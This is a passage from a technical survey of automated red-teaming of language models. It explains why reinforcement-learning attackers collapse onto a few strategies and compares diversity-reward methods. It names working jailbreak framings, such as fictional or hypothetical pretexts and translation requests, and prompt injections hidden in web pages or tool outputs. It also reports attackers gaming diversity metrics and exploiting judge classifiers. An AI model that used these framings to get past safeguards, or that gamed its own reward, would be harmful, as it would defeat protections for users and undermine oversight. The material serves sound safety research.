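where β and γ are weights that the tester sets. The novelty term compares x with the attacker's earlier attempts, while p(x) compares it with language in general. A plain question on a subject that the attacker has never tried does well on both. These methods therefore look for attacks that are unusual for the attacker and still plausible as language.

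Hardy and colleagues distinguish fluent prompts from likely ones, and a grammatical request can be one that no user would ever make. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* uses a fluency term and starts its attacker from a pretrained language model, which already tends to write normal sentences. These steps keep the prompts readable but don't make them representative of what people send.

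The penalty also makes the search miss some real weaknesses. Encoded text, symbol strings found by optimisation and languages scarce in the training data all have high perplexity, and some of them work as attacks. Leaving them out is reasonable if the deployed system has a filter that reliably blocks such text. Otherwise, the tester needs a separate search with γ set to zero, or the coverage figures will include only fluent attacks.

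## Why a search rewarded only for success narrows

An attacker trained only to succeed tends to converge on a few near-identical attacks, a problem called mode collapse. Any optimiser would do this if one attack worked better than the rest. But attackers also narrow when several attacks work equally well, because of how training updates them after successes.

### The feedback loop

Many recent attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, gets a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round runs like this:

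1. The attacker writes a group of attacks that all pursue the same goal, such as getting instructions for one particular crime.
2. The target answers each attack, and the judge gives the attack a mark of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't.
3. The program gives each attack an advantage, which measures how its mark compares with the rest of the group.
4. The update makes the words of attacks with a positive advantage more probable, and the words of attacks with a negative advantage less probable. The changed attacker then writes the next group.

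The advantage of attack i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the attack's mark, r̄ is the average mark in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful attack gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each unsuccessful one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a successful attack | Advantage of an unsuccessful attack |
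|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

When only one attack in a group succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, so the first attack that works on a hard goal can quickly become common. When nearly all the attacks succeed, training pushes hardest against the few that still fail. If all 16 attacks get the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

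The formula doesn't depend on how much the attacks differ. Suppose two approaches, telling a story and asking for a translation, succeed every time. In one group, the attacker happens to write three stories, one translation and 12 attacks that fail. The stories have a total advantage of 5.2, and the translation has 1.7. If each point of advantage raises an approach's relative weight by 10%, stories go from three times as likely as translations to about 4.2 times as likely. The next group will probably contain a higher proportion of stories, even though the translations never failed.

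Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, worked out this effect for models that solve mathematics problems. If two correct answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in ln(π₁/π₂) after one update is

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the size of the update step, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer and K is the group size. The change favours whichever answer is already more likely, and it grows as the gap widens.

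They also ran a toy experiment with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Even when the three correct outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the samples made one of them dominant in all five runs, though not always the same one. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so anyone watching only the success rate would have missed the collapse.

An approach can also disappear altogether. If the attacker uses it once in 1,000 attacks, about 98% of groups of 16 won't contain it. In those groups it can't receive an advantage, and its probability falls as other approaches gain. Lochab and colleagues call this irreversible, which is probably too strong for a language model, because an update on one attack also changes the probability of similar ones. Still, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found the same tendency in standard GRPO, which favoured solutions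 that were already likely and produced steadily less varied samples.

### Collapse in earlier attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher to write the questions as well. A classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. When the researchers simply sampled half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised this rate to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". Much of the gain may therefore come from finding the same weakness repeatedly.

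The researchers had expected some collapse, so they added a penalty for moving away from the attacker's starting model. With a weight of 0.4 on the penalty and 0.6 on success, the questions were about as varied and as effective as questions that people had written for an earlier dataset. The attacker that kept asking about invisibility had a penalty weight of 0.3. The penalty preserves variety only indirectly, by keeping the attacker close to a model that already writes varied text.

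In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) added a diversity term to the attacker's reward, which was higher when the prompts in a batch were farther apart in the target model's embeddings. With this term, their attackers got toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small early model, in 31% of attempts. When they removed it, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. In a second experiment, where the attacker tried to get false statements from a GPT-3 model, it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples without the diversity term.

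The 0% result is surprising for a search rewarded only for success. One classifier rewarded the attacker and another counted toxic replies, so the attacker may have learned to exploit the first one's errors. In any case, an attacker can lose variety without becoming more successful. Neither team used GRPO, so the loss of variety doesn't depend on comparing attacks within a group.

### Reproducing the collapse with newer models

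In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with GRPO against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attacker came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

To counter this narrowing, Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded randomness in the attacker's choice of the first five tokens of each attack, where the approach usually becomes clear. Self-BLEU fell from 0.42 to 0.30, which means less shared wording, and mean embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34. But attack success fell by about ten percentage points, and the new variety was mostly superficial, such as replacing the novel with a documentary or a training course. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Another method, which adjusted the updates to hold the randomness steady, left both success and variety almost unchanged. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers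 can satisfy even explicit diversity terms by rewording a few strategies.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced the collapse with open-weight models. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Its only reward was the verdict of a single classifier. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

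To measure the narrowing, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours and calculated the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour. Retained diversity is this distance divided by its value for the untrained attacker, so 0.75 means the distance has fallen by a quarter.

After 24 attacker updates, retained diversity in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, retained diversity rose well above 1 before it fell, so someone who ran only a short experiment could have concluded that training makes attackers more varied.

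A program also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Across the runs, hypothetical framing (which includes fiction) grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for a change of format, such as a translation or summary, fell from 53% to 16%. The runs ended with quite different mixes, though. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run, while no family had more than 32% in another, even though the attacker had lost about the same amount of spread in both.

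### Freezing the target and slowing the attacker

In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause. One run repeated the earlier set-up, in which attacker and target train together. Another kept the target frozen, and a third trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Each condition had only one run, and all three used the same random seed. The success rates below are all against the untrained target, so they are comparable.

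| Condition | Retained diversity, iteration 12 | Retained diversity, iteration 24 | ASR per attempt, iteration 12 | ASR per attempt, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained target, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen target had lost half its spread, while the one facing a co-trained target had lost about a tenth. By iteration 24 they were almost level. Tava concludes that training the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. Only the comparison at iteration 12 was planned in advance, so the later figures are exploratory.

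The half-rate attacker kept the most diversity, but partly because it had learned less. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, its retained diversity averaged 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the co-trained attacker with the full learning rate, although each average comes from very few checkpoints.

### Which of the six causes fits

Tava considered six possible causes: adaptation by the target, higher success rates for some attacks, amplification of that difference by the reward, a cap on the number of attacks used in each update, the size of the updates, and the diversity measure itself.

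Capping each update at 512 randomly drawn attacks made little difference, because the sample was about as varied as the full set. Large updates can't be the main cause of the narrowing, because the half-rate run had only small ones and still lost 30% of its spread. The attacker also narrowed against a frozen target, so narrowing doesn't require the target to adapt. But each target update took only about 12 training steps, and training the target more thoroughly might have a larger effect.

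Part of the fall in diversity comes from how it was measured. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusting for length raised the final retained diversity from 0.552 to 0.68 with the co-trained target, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen one, and from 0.705 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. Length therefore explains about half of the fall in the run at half the learning rate and much less in the other two.

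The evidence favours the remaining pair of causes: some attacks work better than others, and the reward amplifies the difference. For each of the 72 attacker updates in the three earlier runs, Tava compared the successful attacks with all attacks on the same behaviours. The successful attacks were closer together in all 72 updates. If success didn't depend on the kind of attack, they would on average be as spread out as the rest. In the first three updates of these runs, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of all attacks but 10% to 18% of successful ones. By the last three updates, it made up 41% to 74% of all attacks.

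The three newer runs showed a similar advantage. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous iteration had succeeded. This held both when the target was frozen and immediately after it was updated.

By the last four iterations, at least 80% of the attacks in both full-rate runs began with the same four words. Late in training with the co-trained target, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. If those rates had held, an attacker that split its attempts evenly between the two would have succeeded 57% of the time, so using only the common opening would gain just five points. A tester reading this attacker's output would see few of the other attacks, even though they worked about half the time.

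In the co-trained run, attacks with the common opening had a positive average advantage while that opening was spreading. Once most attacks used it, its success rate largely set the group average, so its advantage fell to about zero and the alternatives had negative advantages. Tava also checked whether the large advantage of a lone success could explain the narrowing. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success accounted for 45% to 66% of the positive advantage at first and 2% to 8% at the end, yet the attacks kept narrowing.

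The link from reward to later attacks remains untested, because Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable, and all three runs used the same reward. If the reward drives the narrowing, the families most over-represented among winners should grow most in the next iteration. The correlation between over-representation and growth was 0.30 to 0.65 in the newer runs, but only −0.01 to 0.15 in the earlier ones. Some amplification is very likely, because the update is designed to make winners more probable, but these results don't show how much of the narrowing it explains.

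### One seed, one judge and one embedding model

The gap at iteration 12 is smaller when the earlier runs are included. The three co-trained attackers in those runs had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen-target figure of 0.496 is still well below all four, but it is 0.27 below their average, compared with 0.40 below 0.891.

The frozen and co-trained runs also had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their retained diversity already differed by 0.16 by the end of the second. The frozen run had made two exceptionally large updates by then, which may have made it narrow sooner. With one seed per condition, we can't separate such chance differences from the effect of freezing the target. Tava's confidence intervals don't solve this, because they cover variation between behaviours, not between runs.

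With only one judge, we also can't tell whether hypothetical framing drew more harmful answers or whether the classifier was just more likely to flag the answers it drew. Bin Safi found that judges can differ widely on fictional framing. Tava suggests adding a second judge with a human audit, and testing the same attacks on another target to see whether the advantage comes from a weakness of Phi-4-mini.

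The retained diversity figures and the family labels all depend on one embedding model. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two other embedding models to measure how much embeddings change when an attack changes strategy. Prompts for the same request had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.72 if they shared a strategy and 0.55 to 0.65 if they didn't. Changing the request but keeping the strategy lowered the similarity much more, to between 0.35 and 0.40.

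Tava compares only attacks on the same behaviour, so differences between requests don't affect its distances. But strategy affects distances much less than the request does, and wording and length affect them too. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even while the attacks within each family moved closer together. An attacker that abandons strategies can therefore get the same score as one that keeps them all but writes more similar attacks within each. To tell the two apart, people would have to label the strategies by hand, which neither study did.

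## Rewarding attacks for being new

If rewarding success alone causes mode collapse, an obvious remedy is to also reward attacks for differing from earlier ones. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have long used such a bonus, which they call curiosity. The hard part in red-teaming is defining "new", because an attacker learns to make whatever changes the definition rewards, including ones unrelated to why an attack works.

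### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added curiosity to the reinforcement learning that Perez and colleagues had used. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and the attacker's reward is

H(y) − β·ln(a(x)/a₀(x)) − λ·ln a(x) + w₁·B₁(x) + w₂·B₂(x),

where a(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and a₀(x) is the probability that its starting model would have written it.

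- **H(y), the harm score,** is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic.
- **The β term, the drift penalty,** is Perez and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the prompts close to natural language.
- **The λ term, the entropy bonus,** is larger for prompts that the attacker seldom writes, so it rewards randomness.
- **B₁, novelty of wording,** is minus the self-BLEU score of x against everything the attacker has written during training.
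- **B₂, novelty of meaning,** is minus the average cosine similarity between the embedding of x and those of all earlier attempts.

The entropy bonus rewards an attacker for choosing prompts randomly, while the novelty terms reward it for prompts that differ from earlier ones. An attacker that picks uniformly at random from ten stock prompts keeps the maximum entropy for ten prompts however long it runs, but its novelty reward falls as it repeats them.

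Hong and colleagues set w₁ and w₂ to 1, λ to 0.01 and β to 0.001. Expanding the logarithms gives −0.011·ln a(x) + 0.001·ln a₀(x), so the reward for randomness has eleven times the weight of the reward for natural text. For targets that follow instructions, they added a penalty equal to another classifier's estimated probability that x is gibberish.

The attacker was the smallest GPT-2 model. The targets, all long out of date, were a GPT-2 that continued film reviews, a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B. The baselines were an attacker trained only for success, one trained with Casper and colleagues' diversity term, and an untrained model with and without example attacks. On film reviews, the curious attacker had about the same attack success rate (ASR) per attempt as the other trained attackers, but its prompts were more varied. On the other two targets, its prompts were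 more varied and succeeded more often, probably because successful prompts were harder to find there.

Hong and colleagues then tested the terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning and left variety of wording unchanged. Adding the novelty terms increased variety, and using all three terms together produced the most. A higher sampling temperature or a stronger drift penalty also made prompts more varied, but the stronger penalty reduced success, and neither change matched the curiosity method.

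"Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models" is best known for reporting 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid them, but some or all of these may be classifier errors. In the four examples printed in the main text, the model politely refuses or corrects a harmless question. One reply, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, explains that a language model can't become a doctor. If this run made 40,000 attempts, as the other instruction-following runs did, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would produce about 200 false positives, roughly the number of prompts reported.

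Adding the terms together also creates a problem when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an exact copy of a successful attack has a harm score of 1, a self-BLEU of 1 and an average similarity of 0.5 to earlier attempts. Ignoring the small terms, its reward is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. A failed attack with new wording might have a self-BLEU and an average similarity of 0.2 each, for a higher reward of 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. This helps the attacker stop repeating attacks it has already found, but against a strong target the attacker can also end up just writing new prompts that fail.

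### DiveR-CT: success as a threshold

*DiveR-CT* deals with this by making success a requirement. Zhao and colleagues maximise novelty on the condition that the average harm score stays above a threshold h. The program does this by maximising

novelty − μ·(h − average harm score), with μ ≥ 0,

and adjusting μ as it goes. When the average harm score is below h, μ rises and success counts for more. When the average is above h, μ falls, and a reply that scores 0.96 soon earns little more than one that scores 0.83. Readability has a threshold of its own. In practice the average harm score swung back and forth across the threshold, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the swings helped the attacker leave familiar topics.

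Their other change concerns the novelty of meaning. Curiosity-driven red-teaming measures this by an attempt's average similarity to all earlier attempts, which barely changes once the history is long. Suppose the attacker has made 100,000 attempts and finds an outlier whose average similarity to them is 0.10. After it has repeated the outlier 1,000 times, the average similarity is (100,000 × 0.10 + 1,000)/101,000, or about 0.11, so the thousandth copy gets nearly the same reward as the first.

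*DiveR-CT* compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history contains 16 copies of the outlier, the next copy has a similarity of 1 to all its neighbours, so the attacker has to try something different.

The main target was again the instruction-following GPT-2, and the attacker was a copy of the same model. To compare methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues tuned the curious attacker's weight on harm so that its success matched *DiveR-CT*'s at three levels. The Vendi scores below are divided by the number of attacks compared, so the maximum is 1.

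| ASR per attempt, curiosity | ASR per attempt, *DiveR-CT* | Vendi score, curiosity | Vendi score, *DiveR-CT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 87% | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| 69% | 69% | 0.084 | 0.123 |
| 44% | 49% | 0.083 | 0.128 |

*DiveR-CT*'s attacks were more varied at an 87% success rate than the curious attacker's were at 44%, so their variety didn't come from sacrificing success. An attacker trained only for success scored 0.010 for variety, as low as if it had repeated a single attack.

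Most of the gain seems to come from the threshold. At 69% success, *DiveR-CT* scored 0.117 when it measured novelty against the whole history and 0.123 when it used nearest neighbours, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Giving the curious attacker nearest neighbours did raise its score, from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate. The whole-history version of *DiveR-CT* also had the highest mean embedding distance of all the variants at 69% success, which is what its reward measured, although its wording was more repetitive.

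The curious attacker's success rate fell sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at its default weights, as would be expected when the reward is a sum of terms. *DiveR-CT*'s attacks succeeded more often and were more varied. When Zhao and colleagues switched the judge to Llama Guard 2, which detects more kinds of harm, *DiveR-CT* found cybersecurity attacks that hadn't appeared before.

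A diversity term can still make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding one when training attackers from Qwen3-8B sometimes improved both the variety of attacks and their success on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Choosing the goals before the attacks

Curiosity and *DiveR-CT* leave it to the attacker to decide what harm to aim for. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took that choice away. Their method, developed at OpenAI, works as follows:

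1. A language model writes a long list of varied goals, or extracts them from an existing set of attacks. For each goal it also writes an example attack and a criterion for success.
2. The program turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question. A second language model answers it for every reply, and its probability of "yes" is the success score for that goal.
3. The attacker receives a goal and its example, and writes an attack.
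4. The program reports whether the attack succeeded and whether it was too close to earlier ones, then asks for a different attack on the same goal. Training allows five attempts per goal.

From the second attempt on, the attacker earns more for differing from its earlier attempts. An ordinary embedding distance would partly measure the goal, so Beutel and colleagues remove the goal first. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch and find the directions that these span. If P is the projection onto those directions, an attack with embedding v has the style vector

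s = v − vP.

The style reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between s and the style vector of any earlier attempt at that goal.

The full reward multiplies scores for success, closeness to the example (first attempt only), difference in style (later attempts only) and brevity. A failed attack therefore gets almost no reward, however new it is.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was a model about the size of GPT-3.5 without safety training. In the first experiment, the attacker hid instructions in web pages or tool outputs. Its goals were mostly harmless, such as making the target include a certain link. The researchers trained the attacker on web pages and tested it on tool outputs, with 1,102 new goals and ten attempts at each. They trained each method three times.

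| Attacker | ASR per attempt | Distance overall | Distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Trained on goals, single attempts | 32% ± 10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Trained on goals, several attempts | 42% ± 4 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Several attempts, style reward | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training on goals raised success from 2% to at least 32% with almost no loss of overall distance. The evidence for the style reward is less clear. Its average of 0.62 is the highest among the trained attackers, but it is well within the error bars of the other two.

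The change over the ten attempts is better evidence. Attacks became more varied with each attempt only for the attackers trained on several attempts. In one example, the attacker trained on single attempts wrote identical injections on its first and tenth tries. The distances in the table compare attacks on all the goals together, so they largely hide such repetition.

The curious attacker couldn't be included in this experiment because it needs a single judge for all attacks. Beutel and colleagues included it in a second experiment, on jailbreaks, which used OpenAI's moderation classifier to judge whether attacks succeeded.

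| Attacker | ASR per attempt | Distance overall | Distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for success | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Trained on goals, single attempts | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Trained on goals, several attempts | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
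| Several attempts, style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Here the attacker trained with the style reward clearly beats single attempts on the style measure, but it was also trained on that measure. The curious attacker's distance was four times that of the attacker trained only for success, yet Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

Most attacks in this experiment did not achieve their assigned goals. By the goals' own criteria, 15% of attacks succeeded for the attacker trained on single attempts, and 3% for those trained on several. An attack that ignored its goal could still get half the maximum score, because success was measured as the average of the goal's own score and the moderation score. In a further test, with one run per variant, staying close to the varied examples increased variety much more than the goal scores did, which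 had little effect.

### ToxiPrompt: novelty first, harm second

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, separate the two aims in time. In the first stage, the attacker trains only for novelty of wording and meaning, and another model paraphrases the results to widen the pool. The second stage starts from those prompts and trains mainly for toxic replies, with a small novelty term. At the end, the program keeps the version of the attacker with the best harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T,

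2DT/(D + T),

which is high only if both are high.

The target was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Toxicity here is a classifier's score for the worst of several replies, so it isn't an attack success rate.

| Attacker | Toxicity | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.158 | 0.466 | 0.244 |
| GBRT, which optimises prompts by gradient | 0.467 | 0.403 | 0.524 |
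| GFlowNet, which samples by reward | 0.568 | 0.433 | 0.567 |
| CALM, a later curiosity method | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.680 |
| *ToxiPrompt* | 0.651 | 0.030 | 0.779 |

*ToxiPrompt* leads on every measure, but the printed prompts show how it got such a low self-BLEU. Its five most toxic examples each combine a harmful request or statement with a string of unrelated words, many of them obscene, in several languages. Adding random strings is an easy way to lower self-BLEU. The obscenities may also explain part of the toxicity, since the target often repeats them.

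The comparison includes no measure of variety in meaning or technique. On Mistral-7B, *ToxiPrompt* and the GFlowNet method had nearly the same toxicity (0.546 and 0.543), so *ToxiPrompt*'s higher harmonic mean there comes from self-BLEU. In samples drawn from each method's worst replies, three human raters found *ToxiPrompt*'s more harmful than CALM's (0.85 compared with 0.52). These ratings support the claim about harm but don't measure variety. Training *ToxiPrompt* took up to 80 hours, compared with up to 50 for the curiosity method.

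### How attackers game diversity rewards

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness directly in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, learns prompt injection with GRPO and has no drift penalty. Without a diversity reward, it settles on one pattern, often a fixed opening and ending around the instruction it has to deliver. They trained further versions with a diversity reward and measured the similarity between attacks in four ways, including BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, and a GPT-4o-mini judge, which answers 1 if two attacks use the same strategy and 0 if they don't.

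| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Judged "same strategy" | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered instructions, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
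| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every diversity reward increased diversity on its own measure, and the attack success rate stayed at 97% or more. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded on BLEU changed capital letters and mixed in different filler words. The attacker rewarded on embeddings put an irrelevant trivia question in front of an otherwise unchanged attack.

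A measure outside the reward sometimes exposes this. The BLEU reward cut shared wording to almost nothing, but embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the judge still classified 63% of pairs as using the same strategy. The problem was harder to detect with the embedding reward because all four measures improved.

The judge did badly even when it wasn't part of the reward. It found a shared strategy in only 1% of pairs from the attacker that added trivia questions. It also rated nearly every pair of unaltered instructions as using different strategies, though these contain no attack technique and differ only in the task requested. It seems to detect repeated templates but count most other differences as differences in strategy.

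Wen and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds led to different strategies. Training several attackers therefore offers some diversity without a diversity reward that they could game. If there were five strategies and each run were equally likely to settle on any of them, five runs would find 3.4 different strategies on average. Each extra run takes more compute, though, and the rarest strategies may still never appear.

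### Do style-only distances help?

An attack's goal affects its embedding much more than its strategy does. One solution is to remove the goal before measuring distance, as Beutel and colleagues do. Song and colleagues use a similar step in *CoFiBreak*, which trains an attacker for multi-turn conversations.

Removing the goal's effect on the embedding doesn't solve the problem that Wen and colleagues found, where adding a trivia question makes an attack look new. The question has nothing to do with the goal, so its own effect on the embedding largely remains. Beutel and colleagues' attacker could also raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so their reward includes a penalty for length. The penalty limits how much padding an attack can carry, but it also counts against attacks that need to be long, and it does nothing about short padding or capital letters.

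A more direct test is to delete the addition and run the attack again. If the attack works equally well without it, the addition wasn't part of the attack and shouldn't count as new. This takes extra queries for each successful attack, and more if the target's answers vary, so it suits a final check better than every step of training.

### Do judged technique labels help?

Another reply is to reward the technique itself. Song and colleagues have a language model label every turn of a conversation with techniques from a fixed list. Only sufficiently successful attacks can earn a diversity reward. For an attack in which technique k makes up a share pₖ of the labels, the main part of the reward is

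−Σ pₖ ln p̄ₖ,

where p̄ₖ is the average share of that technique among the successful attacks in the group.

In the earlier group, three stories and one translation succeeded, and GRPO gave them all the same advantage. With the technique reward, each story scores −ln 0.75 = 0.29 and the translation scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39, so the update favours translation, the technique that was at risk of disappearing. The reward can only preserve techniques that the attacker still tries occasionally.

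The results are the best evidence that a diversity reward can produce new techniques. Song and colleagues trained *CoFiBreak* against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then counted its successful techniques using a different, more detailed list than the one used in the reward. Learning to satisfy the reward's list therefore wouldn't automatically raise the count. Across three frontier models, *CoFiBreak* found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful techniques as the strongest baseline. Within ten tries, its attacks worked on 98.8% of one benchmark's requests against the training target, and on 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, which it hadn't been trained against.

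An attacker can still game the score. Song and colleagues deliberately let an attack add a neglected technique in one turn while keeping the one that already works, and their formula subtracts a little for mixing techniques. With the averages above, a conversation that is four-fifths story and one-fifth translation still scores about 0.36, slightly more than a pure story. Requiring success doesn't prevent this, because the whole conversation can succeed without the translation contributing. Deleting the added turn would again be a useful test of whether it contributed.

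Labels from a fixed list seem safer than the open question Wen and colleagues asked their judge. A trivia question makes two attacks different, but it doesn't match the description of any listed technique. This advantage depends on the judge applying the descriptions strictly, and an attacker trained against the judge for long enough may find its mistakes.

### Do fixed lists help?

A fixed list of techniques also shows which ones have not yet succeeded. If an attacker has succeeded with 12 of 30 techniques, a tester can assign it the other 18 instead of hoping that a novelty reward leads it to them. Rewording an old success doesn't count as a new technique, provided that the attacks are labeled correctly.

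In the jailbreak experiment by Beutel and colleagues, the attacker was given a specific goal for every attack, but its attacks usually didn't pursue it because the moderation score alone could earn half the reward. In the prompt-injection experiment, an attack could succeed only by meeting the goal's own criterion, and the trained attackers did so in 32% to 42% of attempts. The reward should therefore make following the assigned goal or technique a condition of success, for example by multiplying the scores instead of averaging them.

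A fixed list still gives no credit for unlisted techniques, so *PIPETTE* learns the list during the search. It breaks successful prompt injections into reusable components, such as the claim that the user's task is already finished, and rewards new successes that the existing components can't explain. The list can then grow without anyone naming the techniques first. But the program has to separate technique from topic and padding by itself. If it treats a trivia question as a new component, the attacker can earn the reward without finding a new technique.

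## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A novelty bonus changes the reward, but training still maximises its expected value, Σ a(x)·R(x), where a(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x and R(x) is the reward for x. A more basic change is to train the attacker until each attack's probability is proportional to its reward:

a(x) = R(x)/Z,

where the normalising constant Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks.

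Suppose only two attacks earn any reward, a strong one with 0.9 and a weak one with 0.3. An attacker that maximises expected reward ends up writing the strong attack every time, for an average reward of 0.9. A proportional sampler divides each reward by their sum, Z = 1.2, so it writes the strong attack 75% of the time and the weak one 25%, for an average of 0.75. Its average reward is a sixth lower, but it keeps producing both attacks.

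Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the feedback loop behind mode collapse to the objective, which multiplies each attack's reward R(x) by its current probability a(x). They cancel a(x) by dividing the reward by it. The pressure on an attack is then R(x) − a(x)·Z, where Z is the total reward over all attacks. This is positive if the attack is too rare for its reward, negative if it is too common, and zero when a(x) = R(x)/Z.

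They estimate a(x) by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. Attacks in free text rarely repeat word for word, so nearly every count would be one and the correction would have almost no effect. But a language model can calculate the exact probability of any text, and generative flow networks use that probability instead of counts.

### Generative flow networks and trajectory balance

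*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for problems such as designing new molecules. Laboratories test candidate molecules in a few large batches, so a batch of near-copies wastes most of the tests.

*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares a GFlowNet to water running through branching pipes. For text, Z units of water enter at the empty page. At each junction the water divides among the possible next tokens, and the amount that reaches a finished text x should equal its reward, R(x). A drop then reaches x with probability R(x)/Z.

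The training loss follows in three steps:

1. The attacker's probability of writing x, a(x), is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn.
2. If the attacker samples in proportion to reward, Z·a(x) = R(x) for every x.
3. Taking logarithms and squaring the mismatch gives the trajectory-balance loss, (ln Z + ln a(x) − ln R(x))².

Adding up the rewards of all possible texts is impossible, so the program learns their sum, Z, instead. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every text, the attacker samples texts exactly in proportion to their reward.

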